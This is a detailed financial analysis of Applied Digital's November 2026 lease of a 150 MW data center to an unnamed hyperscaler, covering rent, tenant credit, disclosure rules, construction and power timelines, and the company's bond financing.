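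Scott reports that the investment bank Roth Capital sees the November lease's higher rent per megawatt as support for its long-held view of where Applied Digital's rents are heading. The company's own leases provide only limited support for an upward trend, because rents from investment-grade tenants stayed flat through four leases in eight months and then rose in one. The June and November leases have the same target for first delivery, so a later opening date can't explain the increase.

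The increase may also reflect higher construction costs. If Applied Digital sets rents to reach a target yield, a building that costs 15% more will rent for about 15% more, and the company will earn the same percentage return as before. The higher rent would then bring little benefit to shareholders.

Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, expects political opposition to slow data center construction, "though probably not until 2028", according to Prior. Fewer new buildings would normally push rents up. But Buchbinder also cites estimates that the six largest US hyperscalers will spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, which could make them less willing to pay.

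Higher market rents would help Applied Digital mainly on space it has not yet leased, since the November lease probably sets the rent for all 33 years. If inflation averaged 2% a year, a 3% escalator would raise the rent slightly faster than prices. If the rent stayed level instead, the $300 million due in the last year of the base term would buy about as much as $210 million does when the lease begins.

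## The unnamed tenant and its credit

Everything Applied Digital expects to earn from the November lease depends on one company paying rent for 18 years. Faisal reports that Applied Digital describes the tenant only as a "tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler". The other press reports of the announcement don't name it either.

### What the description gives away

Investment grade covers every rating from BBB- to AAA, and the November phrase would fit a company anywhere in that range. "Tier-one" is not a rating term and may refer to the size of the tenant's business rather than its credit. Applied Digital used stronger wording in April 2026, when it introduced hyperscaler B, the tenant at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, as a "new U.S. based high investment-grade hyperscaler".

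A rating near the bottom of that range would help explain why the November tenant pays more than the earlier hyperscalers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the tenant also seems to pay higher rent than CoreWeave, which is not investment grade.

Applied Digital has usually said when a tenant was a returning customer. In May, it wrote that "the same" hyperscaler had signed again, and in its July results it called the Delta Forge 2 lease the "third consecutive with this customer". The reports of the November lease contain no such statement. Prior comes closest, describing the June tenant as "a separate investment-grade hyperscaler", but gives no basis for "separate". If Prior is right, the November tenant is either hyperscaler A, which leased Polaris Forge 2, or a company new to Applied Digital.

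The tenant's identity affects how much of Applied Digital's future rent depends on a single customer. The shares in this table are based on the leases' base-term values.

| If the November tenant is | Hyperscaler B | CoreWeave | Hyperscaler A | New customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new customer | 49% | 26% | 12% | 13% |
| Hyperscaler A | 49% | 26% | 25% | none |
| Hyperscaler B | 62% | 26% | 12% | none |

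Hyperscaler B accounts for about half of contracted revenue even if it did not sign the November lease. In July, *Applied Digital's AI Pivot Turns Bitcoin Miner into $36bn Landlord* (2026) put the combined share of hyperscaler B and CoreWeave at close to 90%. The combined share is now 75% if another company signed the November lease, and 88% if hyperscaler B did.

### Why tenants want secrecy, and what US rules allow

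Hyperscalers compete for a small number of sites with enough power. A public lease would show a tenant's rivals where and when it is adding computing capacity, and how much. It would also show other landlords what rent the tenant is willing to pay. Landowners and contractors may raise their prices once they know a very rich company is behind a project, and a famous name can attract local opposition.

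A large tenant can also get public bodies to withhold its name. According to *Applied Digital's AI Pivot Turns Bitcoin Miner into $36bn Landlord*, Louisiana's economic development office announced the $3.6 billion investment at Delta Forge 1 without naming hyperscaler B. Several utilities in the state, also according to the article, handle large power requests under a framework that seals any material identifying the tenant, with labels such as "Attorneys' Eyes Only".

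US securities rules can allow a company to leave a tenant unnamed. In Form 8-K, the notice filed after major events, a listed company must name the parties to a material contract signed outside the ordinary course of business. Leasing data centers is Applied Digital's ordinary business, so it may not have to report a lease this way unless its business depends substantially on that lease. When a company must publish a contract, it can black out details that are not material and that it treats as private, without prior permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's staff can still ask for the full text.

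Accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much that customer paid, but not who it is. The threshold applies to revenue the company has already recognized, so the November tenant can't appear in this disclosure until its lease starts in 2028. Until 2020, the SEC also required companies to name any customer of that size whose loss would seriously harm them. It now asks companies instead to describe any material dependence on certain customers.

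Applied Digital can withhold the tenant's name, but antifraud rules still apply to whatever it discloses. It could face lawsuits and SEC action if it falsely called the tenant investment grade.

### Why lenders care more about the rating

The rent repays the project loans, so small differences in a tenant's yearly risk of default matter to lenders because they add up over a long lease. For illustration, a tenant with a 0.2% chance of default each year has about a 96% chance of getting through 18 years without one, compared with about 70% for a tenant with a 2% yearly chance. This is why lenders treat a strong company and a fairly weak one so differently even when neither is likely to fail next year.

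Applied Digital has already borrowed against the rent of a tenant it hadn't publicly named. In its April 2026 results, it reported selling $2.15 billion of notes with a 6.75% coupon to pay for Polaris Forge 2, the campus of that tenant, "hyperscaler A". Its earlier notes, which depend on CoreWeave's rent, pay 9.25%. Applied Digital sold the Polaris Forge 2 notes in a private offering, so the buyers may have learned the tenant's name under a confidentiality agreement.

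The tenant's name still matters to investors who want to limit their exposure to any one company. A fund that already owns a hyperscaler's bonds may not want to depend on that company's rent too. Applied Digital's public shareholders can't check for this overlap.

### Which company owes the rent

Applied Digital has not disclosed whether the hyperscaler or one of its subsidiaries signed the November lease, or whether a parent company guaranteed it. These arrangements can be complicated, as Applied Digital's leases with CoreWeave show.

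On March 30, 2026, Applied Digital and CoreWeave changed the leases on the first two CoreWeave buildings at Polaris Forge 1. CoreWeave transferred the whole lease on the 150 MW building to a wholly owned subsidiary, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. At the 100 MW building, CoreWeave kept the lease on two of the four data halls, and the subsidiary took over the other two on substantially the same terms. Applied Digital said in an SEC filing that CoreWeave's original lease on those other two halls resumes if the subsidiary's lease ends early.

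CoreWeave also gave Applied Digital "springing" guarantees, which make the parent responsible for the subsidiary's obligations if specified events occur. For the parent's lease at the 100 MW building, CoreWeave provided a $50 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if CoreWeave doesn't. At a rent of about $1.49 million per megawatt a year, $50 million would cover about four months of rent for that building, or eight months for the half that the parent still leases.

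In its April results, Applied Digital gave CoreWeave's own credit rating as BB and the rating of debt that CoreWeave had refinanced as A3, which is well inside investment grade. The Energy Mag misreads this as a rise in CoreWeave's own rating from BB to A3. The debt probably earned the better rating because the subsidiary that owes it has assets and customer contracts that CoreWeave's other creditors can't easily reach.

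Applied Digital doesn't seem to count the subsidiary as an investment-grade tenant. Stenlund reports an investment-grade share of about 75%, which leaves out all of CoreWeave's leases. Including the rent the subsidiary took over would raise the share to about 87%.

The parent guarantees matter less for CoreWeave than they would for a hyperscaler. CoreWeave's subsidiary may be a safer tenant than its parent, so the parent's guarantee adds little if the whole group is in trouble. A hyperscaler's subsidiary might own only the right to use one building, in which case almost all the value of the lease would come from the parent's guarantee.

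### CoreWeave's condition

CoreWeave's share of Applied Digital's contracted revenue fell from 100% to about 69% with the first hyperscaler lease, 35% by the end of May 2026 and 26% with the November lease. The share fell because other leases increased the total, not because CoreWeave's commitments shrank.

CoreWeave still pays almost all the rent that Applied Digital collects, because no other AI tenant has a building in operation. That will change only as the hyperscaler campuses open.

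Investors in CoreWeave's debt are worried. Scott reports that the company's bonds due in 2031 were yielding close to 18% on November 25. That is far more than a company with a BB rating would normally have to pay. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and at 18% a five-year bond with a 9% coupon would sell for about 72 cents on the dollar. If safe government bonds pay 4% and investors expect to recover 40% of their money in a default, an 18% yield corresponds to a default risk of about 23% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because investors also demand extra return for holding a volatile bond that may be hard to sell.

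CoreWeave expects interest expense of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Scott. Its rent to Applied Digital should be roughly $150 million a quarter once all three of its buildings are open, or about a seventh of that interest. Scott argues that the real risk is that CoreWeave's lenders will stop supporting it. The lenders have good reason to make sure it pays this rent, because its computers can't earn anything without a building and power. But they could still decide that a campus was no longer worth keeping, particularly if the price of AI computing had fallen.

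### What take-or-pay can't protect against

Take-or-pay protects Applied Digital if CoreWeave loses customers, but only while CoreWeave can still pay. If it can't, the outcome depends mostly on bankruptcy law.

A US company reorganizing under Chapter 11 can keep a lease or reject it. To keep it, the company must make up any missed rent and show that it can continue paying. If it rejects the lease, the landlord gets the building back and can claim lost rent. For a lease of real property, the law limits that claim to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. The landlord can also claim any rent already overdue.

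This limit can eliminate most of a long contract's value. Suppose the November tenant went bankrupt nine years into the lease, with nine years and $2.7 billion of level rent remaining. Fifteen percent of the remaining term is 1.35 years, so Applied Digital could claim only about $405 million. Without collateral, it would be paid alongside the tenant's other unsecured creditors, and at 40 cents on the dollar it would receive $162 million. A parent company that had guaranteed the lease and was still solvent could owe the full amount.

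A struggling tenant could also demand lower rent by threatening to reject the lease. Applied Digital would have little reason to agree if another company wanted the building. At current rents it might even earn more, because the November tenant is paying more than CoreWeave. But CoreWeave is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which would also make replacement tenants scarce. As Prior notes, Applied Digital warns in its annual report that it might not be able to lease a building again "in a timely or profitable manner".

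The hyperscalers' other businesses are therefore a large part of their appeal as tenants. Income from Amazon's retail business or Google's advertising could still cover the rent after an AI slump that ruined a company like CoreWeave. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, made a related argument in July when explaining why the company doesn't lease to AI model developers. He told analysts that views of which developer was strongest had changed repeatedly in 18 months.

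### Can the hyperscalers afford it?

According to Prior, the forecast cash shortfall at the six largest US hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027 is based on Bloomberg estimates of free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from its operations minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets. A company with negative free cash flow must borrow, sell shares or use its savings to cover the difference.

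Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet each generated more than $90 billion in cash from operations in 2024, at least 300 times the average annual rent on the November lease. Their free cash flow turns negative when they choose to spend even more than that on new capacity, which is a very different problem from CoreWeave's. If money became tight, they could order fewer chips and buildings long before they had trouble paying rent.

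Their credit ratings reflect that strength, although the range is wide. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA-. Oracle, another large cloud company, was rated BBB, two steps above speculative grade. These ratings don't identify the November tenant, but a few years of heavy borrowing would matter much more to a company rated BBB than to one rated AAA.

Ratings can also change a lot in 18 years. General Electric had a AAA rating from S&P until 2009 and was down to BBB+ by 2018, though it kept paying its debts. If the November tenant's rating fell similarly, Applied Digital might not lose any rent, but lenders would be more cautious when it needed to replace its construction loans.

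Faisal argues that hyperscalers sign this early because sites with grid connections and permits are scarce, and a lease keeps a site away from rivals. A lease also suits a company that is short of cash for the next two years, because Applied Digital has to raise the money for the building and the tenant probably pays no rent until 2028, after the period the Bloomberg estimates cover. The tenant will still need to buy the computers, which usually cost much more than the building.

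Most hyperscalers can borrow more cheaply than Applied Digital, so leasing costs them more than building would if they had the site and the time. They also owe the rent, but under US accounting rules a lease doesn't appear as a debt on the tenant's balance sheet until the tenant gets the space. A hyperscaler can therefore sign many leases before its reported debt increases. Rating agencies can find these commitments in the notes to its accounts, and enough of them could weaken the credit rating that makes it an attractive tenant.

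The cash shortage threatens Applied Digital's future leases more immediately than the one it signed in November. If the hyperscalers cut spending in 2027, some of its unleased sites could sit empty, but the November tenant would still owe its full rent.

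## Building and powering 150 MW by 2028

To meet its target, Applied Digital had to start delivery by the end of June 2028, a little over 19 months after it announced the lease.

### Where the capacity will be

Scott places the lease at Polaris Forge 1 but gives no source, and the other press reports name no campus.

Scott could still be right about the site, even though CoreWeave has leased all 400 MW that he attributes to Polaris Forge 1. Applied Digital said in 2025 that the campus could grow to 1 GW, according to the stock research site TipRanks. If he is right, a fourth building would bring the campus to 550 MW, and CoreWeave would have been its only tenant until November.

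Applied Digital's forecast also suggests that the lease is at an existing campus. In October the company expected to sign about 250 MW of "expansion leases" by the end of the year, with rents more than 15% higher and possibly longer terms, according to Quartr's *Applied Digital Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), a machine-written digest. The November lease fits that description, with rent about 20% higher and a base term three years longer. "Expansion" probably means more space at a campus the company already has, though it could also mean more space for an existing customer.

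Polaris Forge 2 is another possible site, because hyperscaler A has a right of first refusal over 800 MW there. If the new lease is at that campus, the tenant is probably hyperscaler A or a company that got the space after hyperscaler A turned it down.

A December 7 filing concerns borrowing for a 150 MW building that a Meta subsidiary leases at Delta Forge 1 in Boyce, Louisiana, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026). The building is probably half of hyperscaler B's April lease rather than the subject of the November one, because the April lease covered 300 MW at Delta Forge 1, which has two 150 MW buildings. If so, Meta is hyperscaler B and the source of about half of Applied Digital's contracted revenue.

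Applied Digital also didn't disclose a location when it announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease, according to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus*.

Until the location is known, outsiders can't check whether the building leased in November has permits, a power agreement or local opposition. An existing campus would already have land, roads and a construction workforce, and perhaps spare grid capacity. At a new site, Applied Digital might have to arrange all of these within the same 19 months. The utility and regulatory conditions on the delivery date suggest that some of this work may be unfinished, although companies often include such conditions as a precaution.

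### From signed lease to first rent

Rent on a new data center usually starts when the building is "ready for service", meaning the landlord has finished and tested the space and the tenant can use it.

The developer first needs land, suitable zoning and construction permits. It also needs a utility to study whether the local network can carry the load and to sign an electric service agreement, which sets the terms of supply. The site then needs a substation and sometimes new transmission lines. If the region doesn't have enough generating capacity, someone has to build more, which takes several years.

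The developer must order transformers, switchgear and other large electrical equipment well before installation. Critical equipment can take up to 96 weeks to arrive, according to Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Investor presentation summary*. An item with that lead time, ordered on the day Applied Digital announced the lease, would arrive in late September 2028, after the target date. To have it on site six months before a handover at the end of June, the company would have had to order it by about the end of February 2026, nine months before the announcement. Applied Digital must therefore have ordered its slowest items early, reserved places in its suppliers' queues or found equipment with shorter lead times. Its standard design makes early orders less risky, because the company can use the same equipment at another campus if a lease falls through.

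Crews build the foundations and shell, then install the cooling and electrical systems, which account for most of the work. Applied Digital uses modular construction, so suppliers can assemble some of these systems in factories while crews build the shell. Finally, engineers test everything together. They typically use banks of electric heaters in place of computers to put the building under full load, then cut the grid supply to check that the backup power takes over.

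Applied Digital allows 14 to 18 months to build and commission a standard 150 MW building, according to Basis Desk. Counting from the announcement, that would put completion between late January and late May 2028. Even at the slower pace, the building would be finished about a month before the target.

Applied Digital would have more slack if crews had already started, or if it handed over the first data halls before finishing the rest. It would have less if construction had to wait for the project debt it expects to arrange in early 2027, because an 18-month build starting then would finish in the third quarter of 2028.

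The completion date usually depends on the grid connection and the equipment that takes longest to arrive. A developer that falls behind on construction can add crews and shifts, but it can't do much to speed up a transformer factory or a utility. Dave Nehring, Applied Digital's director of local and regional affairs, told an energy conference in September that power is the first consideration in choosing a site, according to KFGO's *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers* (2026).

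### What the building needs

A rack of recent AI computers can draw about 130 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. At that rate, 150 MW would power about 1,150 AI racks. The chipmaker Nvidia has announced racks that will draw about 600 kilowatts, and 150 MW would power only about 250 of those. Applied Digital has to design the building's pipes and power supply for equipment that may not be on sale yet.

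In a liquid-cooled building, pumps send coolant through metal plates attached to the chips and then to equipment that releases the heat outdoors. The standard design also includes air cooling for parts that produce less heat, such as storage and some network equipment.

Many older data centers evaporate water to get rid of heat. Applied Digital's design recirculates coolant in a closed system, so it uses almost no water after the initial fill. Converge Digest reports near-zero water consumption for Polaris Forge 2. Cooling without evaporation generally takes more electricity in hot weather, but for much of the year North Dakota's air is cold enough to cool the liquid without running refrigeration compressors.

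The power usage effectiveness of 1.18 projected for Polaris Forge 2 therefore may not apply to a building in Louisiana. At that ratio, a data center with 150 MW of computers would draw an average of 177 MW at full load. The grid connection has to be larger than that, and Applied Digital's other campuses suggest roughly by how much.

| Basis for the estimate | Utility power per MW of critical IT load | Utility power for 150 MW |
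|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 2 (280 MW for 200 MW) | 1.40 MW | 210 MW |
| Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 (430 MW for 300 MW each) | 1.43 MW | 215 MW |
| All five campuses in June 2026 (about 2,150 MW for 1,400 MW) | 1.54 MW | 230 MW |

The 150 MW data center would probably need about 215 MW of grid power, because two Applied Digital campuses have exactly that ratio of grid power to data center capacity and Polaris Forge 2 comes close. That would add a tenth to the grid-connected power that the company reported in June.

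The ratio for all five campuses is probably higher because some of them have power the company hasn't leased out yet. Subtracting the three campuses in the first two rows leaves about 1,010 MW of utility power at Polaris Forge 1 and Delta Forge 2. Their 610 MW of leases would need only about 875 MW at the usual ratio, so if the published figures are comparable, the two campuses had about 135 MW to spare. This is well short of 215 MW, so even an expansion of Polaris Forge 1 would probably need more power from the utility.

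### The delivery record

Applied Digital has finished two AI buildings for CoreWeave, both at Polaris Forge 1. The table compares its earlier targets with what has happened since.

| Campus or building | Critical IT load | Earlier target | Result or latest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, first building | 100 MW | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Fully ready in November 2025 |
| Polaris Forge 1, second building | 150 MW | Mid-2026 | Fully operating by early October 2026 |
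| Polaris Forge 1, third building | 150 MW | 2027 | Not yet open |
| Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | First capacity in 2026, all in early 2027 | Same target, none reported open by November 24, 2026 |
| Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | First capacity in mid-2027 | First capacity in first half of 2027, all in early 2028 |
| Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | First capacity in August 2027 | First capacity in second half of 2027, all in second half of 2028 |
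| Delta Forge 2 | 210 MW | First capacity in first quarter of 2028 | First half of 2028 |

Applied Digital finished the first building by the date it gave when CoreWeave became its tenant. But the company had started work in late 2023, long before signing that lease, so construction took about two years. The first building is therefore weak evidence of whether Applied Digital can finish a larger one in 14 to 18 months.

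The second building is a better test, but its result is ambiguous. Applied Digital had scheduled it to "come online in mid-2026". In early October 2026, Prior reported that the campus had reached 250 MW, which means the whole building was operating. The company missed its target by about three months if the target was for the whole building, but may have met it if it was for the first data halls, since the building was already partly operational when Applied Digital wrote its annual report. A similar delay would move a May 2028 handover to August.

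Polaris Forge 2 will soon provide more evidence of how fast Applied Digital can build. The company planned to break ground there in September 2025, open the first capacity in 2026 and have the full campus ready in early 2027, according to TipRanks. It was still giving those dates in October 2026. If it meets them, it will have built 200 MW in roughly a year and a half.

The targets for the later campuses have hardly changed, but most of them are less than a year old. Delta Forge 2's target went from the first quarter to the first half of 2028, which may reflect a small delay or looser wording in press reports.

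### What could delay delivery

Montana-Dakota Utilities agreed in June 2026 to supply power to a 430 MW Applied Digital campus in North Dakota, as Scott (2026) reports in *Montana-Dakota Utilities Signs Power Deal With Applied Digital*. Polaris Forge 3 is the same size. If the agreement is for that campus, it came about a month after Applied Digital announced that site's lease and 14 months before the first capacity was due. The company may therefore have signed the November lease without a final power agreement too.

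A signed agreement doesn't guarantee that power will arrive on time, because the utility may still have to build the connection. But North Dakota's energy companies are keen for the business. Stacy Tschider, chief executive of Rainbow Energy Center, which owns the state's largest coal-fired power plant, told the September conference that the industry should be "laying out the red carpet" for data centers.

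A North Dakota Monitor report on the conference, carried by the Fargo radio station KFGO, describes growing opposition in the state to data centers over their size, noise, water use and distance from homes. Nehring acknowledged that some town halls had been "contentious". In June, Applied Digital answered local questions about roads and water in Ellendale, its most established AI site, according to KSJB's *Applied Digital Answers Ellendale AI Data Center Questions on Roads and Water* (2026). The near-waterless design should help with complaints about water use, but it does not address construction traffic or noise.

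The company's main argument to other towns is how much Ellendale stands to gain. The city annexed Applied Digital's property in early 2025. Its taxable value was $3.5 million at the end of that year, and Mayor Don Flaherty expects it to grow more than tenfold over the next several years. He also expects the campus to employ 300 to 350 people full time, in a city of about 1,100. Nehring said the company would be North Dakota's largest property taxpayer by 2028 or 2029, paying more than $25 million a year. People with a stake in the project made these forecasts, but even half that tax revenue would matter to a town of that size.

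Opposition has not stopped an Applied Digital campus in North Dakota so far. Polaris Forge 2 went ahead near Harwood despite controversy. A year later, KFGO reported on a proposed change to Harwood's charter to make the city's negotiations with industrial companies more transparent. The change could slow future agreements, particularly with tenants that want to stay anonymous.

State law could also change while the building leased in November is under construction. A new legislative committee in North Dakota heard many public complaints about data centers in July 2026, and the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. New limits would most threaten a project that still needed permits. Jeffrey Buchbinder expects a political slowdown in 2028 or later, which would do little harm to a building that was almost finished by then.

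The company's own workload may be a bigger risk than politics. Applied Digital brought 250 MW into service in the year to October 2026 and expects to add more than 600 MW over the following 12 months, according to Quartr. That would leave about 700 MW of its current leases to deliver, including the building leased in November, with nearly all of it due by the end of 2028. To meet that schedule, the company would have to deliver capacity at more than twice its recent pace for two years in a row.

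Applied Digital has also secured up to 1 GW of power in Finland for its first campus abroad, as Prior reported in October. It wants 3.5 to 4 GW in operation by the end of 2030. Reaching 4 GW would mean delivering about 1 GW a year in 2029 and 2030.

Applied Digital uses what it calls a "franchise model", in which a core team repeats the same design at every campus. Crews should get faster with practice, and a transformer meant for one site could go to another that needs it sooner. But a design fault or a late supplier could delay several campuses at once.

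The building leased in November is due at about the same time as Delta Forge 2, so if equipment or skilled workers ran short in early 2028, Applied Digital might have to choose which tenant would wait. Delta Forge 2's tenant, hyperscaler B, is Applied Digital's largest customer, with 810 MW leased across three campuses, and the company would be reluctant to disappoint it. But a long delay to the November building could give that building's tenant a right to leave.

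Polaris Forge 2 should give the first indication of whether the company can keep up. Applied Digital expects to have 300 MW operating in North Dakota by the end of 2026, so it needs to open about 50 MW there in the last weeks of the year. It is due to report its next quarterly results on January 6, 2027.

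## Paying for construction before the rent arrives

Applied Digital probably needs about $1.8 billion to build the data center for the November tenant, and it will have to spend nearly all of that before the tenant pays any rent. The company had $2.95 billion of cash at the end of August 2026. But it had spent about $2.07 billion on buildings and equipment in the previous three months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). Most of the money for the new building will have to come from new borrowing and equity.

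### From signed lease to repaid loan

Equity investors usually pay for the earliest and riskiest work on a site: land, engineering studies, utility deposits and the first equipment orders. They own part of the business and have no fixed date for getting their money back. Few lenders will finance this stage, because a site without a tenant earns no rent to repay them.

After a tenant signs, a developer can fund the first months of construction with a bridge loan, a short-term loan it expects to replace with larger, longer-term debt. In April 2026 Applied Digital was arranging a $300 million bridge loan for CoreWeave's third building at Polaris Forge 1, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Stock Jumps 10% on $7.5B AI Hyperscaler Lease*. The loan was half of a package of up to $600 million. The other half was presumably the credit line, also announced that month, for sites that had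 no lease yet.

The bridge loan didn't have to last long. On June 9, less than seven weeks later, Applied Digital (2026) announced it had priced $1.59 billion of notes, a type of bond, for the same building. The release calls the building the campus's fourth, probably counting an older hall that CoreWeave doesn't lease.

Applied Digital sells these notes through a subsidiary set up for one building or campus. For Polaris Forge 2, the noteholders got first-priority liens on substantially all the assets of the subsidiary and its guarantors, and a claim on the parent's shares in the subsidiary, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Targets $2.15B Bond Sale for North Dakota AI Data Center* (2026). If the subsidiary defaulted, noteholders could take over the project and its lease, but normally not Applied Digital's other campuses.

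While the building is unfinished, however, noteholders have a completion guarantee from Applied Digital, which obliges the parent company to put in more money if the subsidiary needs it to finish on time. If Applied Digital gave the same guarantee for the November building and a $1.8 billion budget overran by 10%, it would have to put in another $180 million.

Only part of the money from the notes is meant for construction. *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) lists the planned uses of the proceeds from the company's December sale. Besides paying for construction, the subsidiary has to repay a bridge loan dated November 20, cover the costs of the sale and put cash into a reserve for future interest. The company hasn't published how much it drew on the bridge loan, so the amount left for construction is unknown.

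Once the building opens, rent typically goes first to any operating costs the landlord bears, then to interest and scheduled loan repayments. Only what remains can go to the owners, and preferred investors are paid before ordinary shareholders.

### Macquarie's preferred equity

The Australian financial group Macquarie agreed to provide up to $5 billion for Applied Digital's campuses as preferred equity, which ranks behind all debt but ahead of ordinary shares. In October 2025 Applied Digital raised $112.5 million from that facility and another $200 million by selling Series G preferred stock, according to the finance site Parameter.

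Macquarie's funding is expensive. Prior reports a rate of 12.75%, or $12.75 million a year for each $100 million. Under the original 2025 agreement, Macquarie also received 15% of the common equity in the AI data center business, which gives it a share of any profit beyond its fixed return.

In exchange, Applied Digital gets money that project lenders count as equity, without having to sell more of its own shares. This is most useful when its share price is low. But the facility's $5 billion is a limit rather than cash on hand, since investors like Macquarie usually provide money project by project, and only when each project meets agreed conditions.

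### Four bond sales in 13 months

The largest note sale helped finance CoreWeave's first two buildings at Polaris Forge 1. Applied Digital said in November 2025 that the $2.35 billion would fund "a portion" of their construction and repay earlier debt. The notes pay a 9.25% coupon, and the company sold them at 97% of face value, according to Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented it.

Applied Digital sold the debt below face value, which raised its cost of borrowing above the coupon rate. It received about $2.28 billion before fees, but pays interest on $2.35 billion and must repay that amount in 2030. The yield, which accounts for both the coupon and the discount, was about 10%.

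Applied Digital's latest note sale came two weeks after the new lease. On December 8, 2026, the company priced $1.49 billion of 8.5% notes at 95.607% of face value, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes* (2026). The proceeds will pay for the 150 MW building at Delta Forge 1 that a Meta subsidiary leases. The yields in the table are calculations that assume a five-year term and interest payments every six months.

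| Priced | Tenant | Critical IT load | Face value | Coupon | Price | Yield | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CoreWeave | 250 MW | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | 97% | 10.0% | 2030 |
| March 2026 | Hyperscaler A | 200 MW | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | 98% | 7.2% | 2031 |
| June 2026 | CoreWeave | 150 MW | $1.59 billion | 7.00% | 100% | 7.0% | 2031 |
| December 2026 | Meta subsidiary | 150 MW | $1.49 billion | 8.50% | 95.6% | 9.6% | 2031 |

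The terms in the March row come from a release by Applied Digital (2026). The first three sales total $6.09 billion, nearly all of the $6.26 billion in long-term debt the company had at the end of August. On its April results call, Applied Digital had put its debt at $2.7 billion.

### What the building is likely to cost

Applied Digital hasn't published a cost for the November building. In October 2025, it put the cost of Polaris Forge 2 at $3 billion and described it as a 300 MW campus. The 300 MW probably isn't critical IT load, because the campus has 280 MW of utility power for 200 MW of critical IT load. Dividing the cost by 200 MW gives $15 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million if the full 300 MW were critical IT load.

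The $3.6 billion investment in Delta Forge 1 works out to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load. At that rate, each of its two buildings would cost about $1.8 billion. The December notes raised about $1.42 billion before fees, or 79% of the cost of one building.

TeraWulf, a competitor that also started in cryptocurrency, seems to be paying more per megawatt. It plans to fund a 401 MW campus in Kentucky with about $5.25 billion of notes and $1 billion of its own equity, according to Ad Valorem's machine-written analysis *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026). That is about $15.6 million per megawatt, although the total includes power infrastructure and may include interest during construction.

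The calculations below assume that the building leased in November costs $12 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion, and that debt covers 80% of it. Applied Digital would then borrow $1.44 billion and need $360 million of equity.

### Testing the chief executive's spread

The November lease fits Wes Cummins's claim that the company gets yields in the low double digits from its customers. If the rent rises 3% a year, the first year's rent would be about $231 million, or 12.8% of the cost of a $1.8 billion building.

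Level rent of $300 million a year would yield 16.7%, which seems too high to count as low double digits. Either the rent rises over time, as the 3% estimate assumes, or the building costs much more than $1.8 billion. It would have to cost about $2.5 billion for level rent to yield 12%.

Cummins's figure of around 7% for borrowing costs looks optimistic. The June notes paid around that rate, but less than three weeks after he gave the figure, Applied Digital priced its December notes to yield about 9.6%.

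The table shows how much of the first year's rent would be left at three interest rates. It assumes operating costs of about 10% of the rent, which Applied Digital might still bear if the tenant reimburses most expenses, as CoreWeave does. The repayment row assumes equal yearly payments that clear the loan over the 18-year base term. The last row assumes that Macquarie or a similar investor supplies all the equity at 12.75%.

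| First full year | 7% interest | 8.5% interest | 9.25% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $231 million | $231 million | $231 million |
| Interest | $101 million | $122 million | $133 million |
| Left after interest | $130 million | $109 million | $98 million |
| Left after operating costs too | $107 million | $86 million | $75 million |
| Left after loan repayments too | $65 million | $49 million | $41 million |
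| Left after the preferred return too | $19 million | $3 million | −$5 million |

Each extra percentage point of interest costs $14.4 million a year, which is small compared with the rent but large compared with what reaches the owners. An increase from 7% to 9.25% removes about a quarter of the money left after interest and all of the money left after the preferred return.

The 8.5% column slightly understates the cost of borrowing on the December terms. To raise $1.44 billion at 95.607% of face value, Applied Digital would have to sell about $1.51 billion of notes. It would pay about $128 million of interest a year and, when the notes fell due, repay $66 million more than it had raised.

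The building yields about 11.5% after operating costs, which is 4.5 percentage points above a borrowing cost of 7% but only about two points above the December yield. If debt covered four-fifths of the cost and 12.75% preferred equity covered the rest, the average financing cost would be about 8.2% with debt at 7% and 10.2% with debt at the December yield.

The first year is the hardest because rent rises after that while the loan payments stay level. By the tenth year, rent would be about $301 million, and the last row of the table would be $82 million, $66 million and $58 million.

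Construction costs could hurt the project's finances more than interest rates. At $15 million per megawatt and 80% debt, the company would borrow $1.8 billion. At 9.25%, it would pay about $209 million a year in interest and principal, slightly more than the first year's rent after operating costs, leaving nothing that year for preferred or ordinary owners. At 7%, about $29 million would be left for them.

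The table also leaves out interest during construction. If Applied Digital sold $1.44 billion of notes at the end of February 2027 and the building opened at the end of May 2028, it would owe 15 months of interest before any rent arrived. That comes to $126 million at 7% or $153 million at 8.5%, less whatever it earned on unspent cash. Companies normally borrow enough at the start to cover these payments, so the interest becomes part of the building's cost. A six-month delay at 8.5% would add $61 million.

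### Rent arrives slowly, and the notes fall due quickly

Applied Digital's contracted revenue far exceeds its debt, but the company will receive most of that revenue in the 2030s and 2040s. The next table compares the minimum rent in the October quarterly report with the coupons on the four sets of notes. The coupons come to about $600 million a year once the company is paying interest on all four.

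| Fiscal year to May | Minimum rent | Share of total | Coupons on the four note issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $468 million | 1% | about $415 million |
| 2028 | $1.58 billion | 4% | about $600 million |
| 2029 | $2.36 billion | 7% | about $600 million |
| 2030 and 2031 | about $4.7 billion | 13% | about $1.2 billion, if refinanced at the same rates |
| Later years | $26.6 billion | 75% | depends on refinancing |

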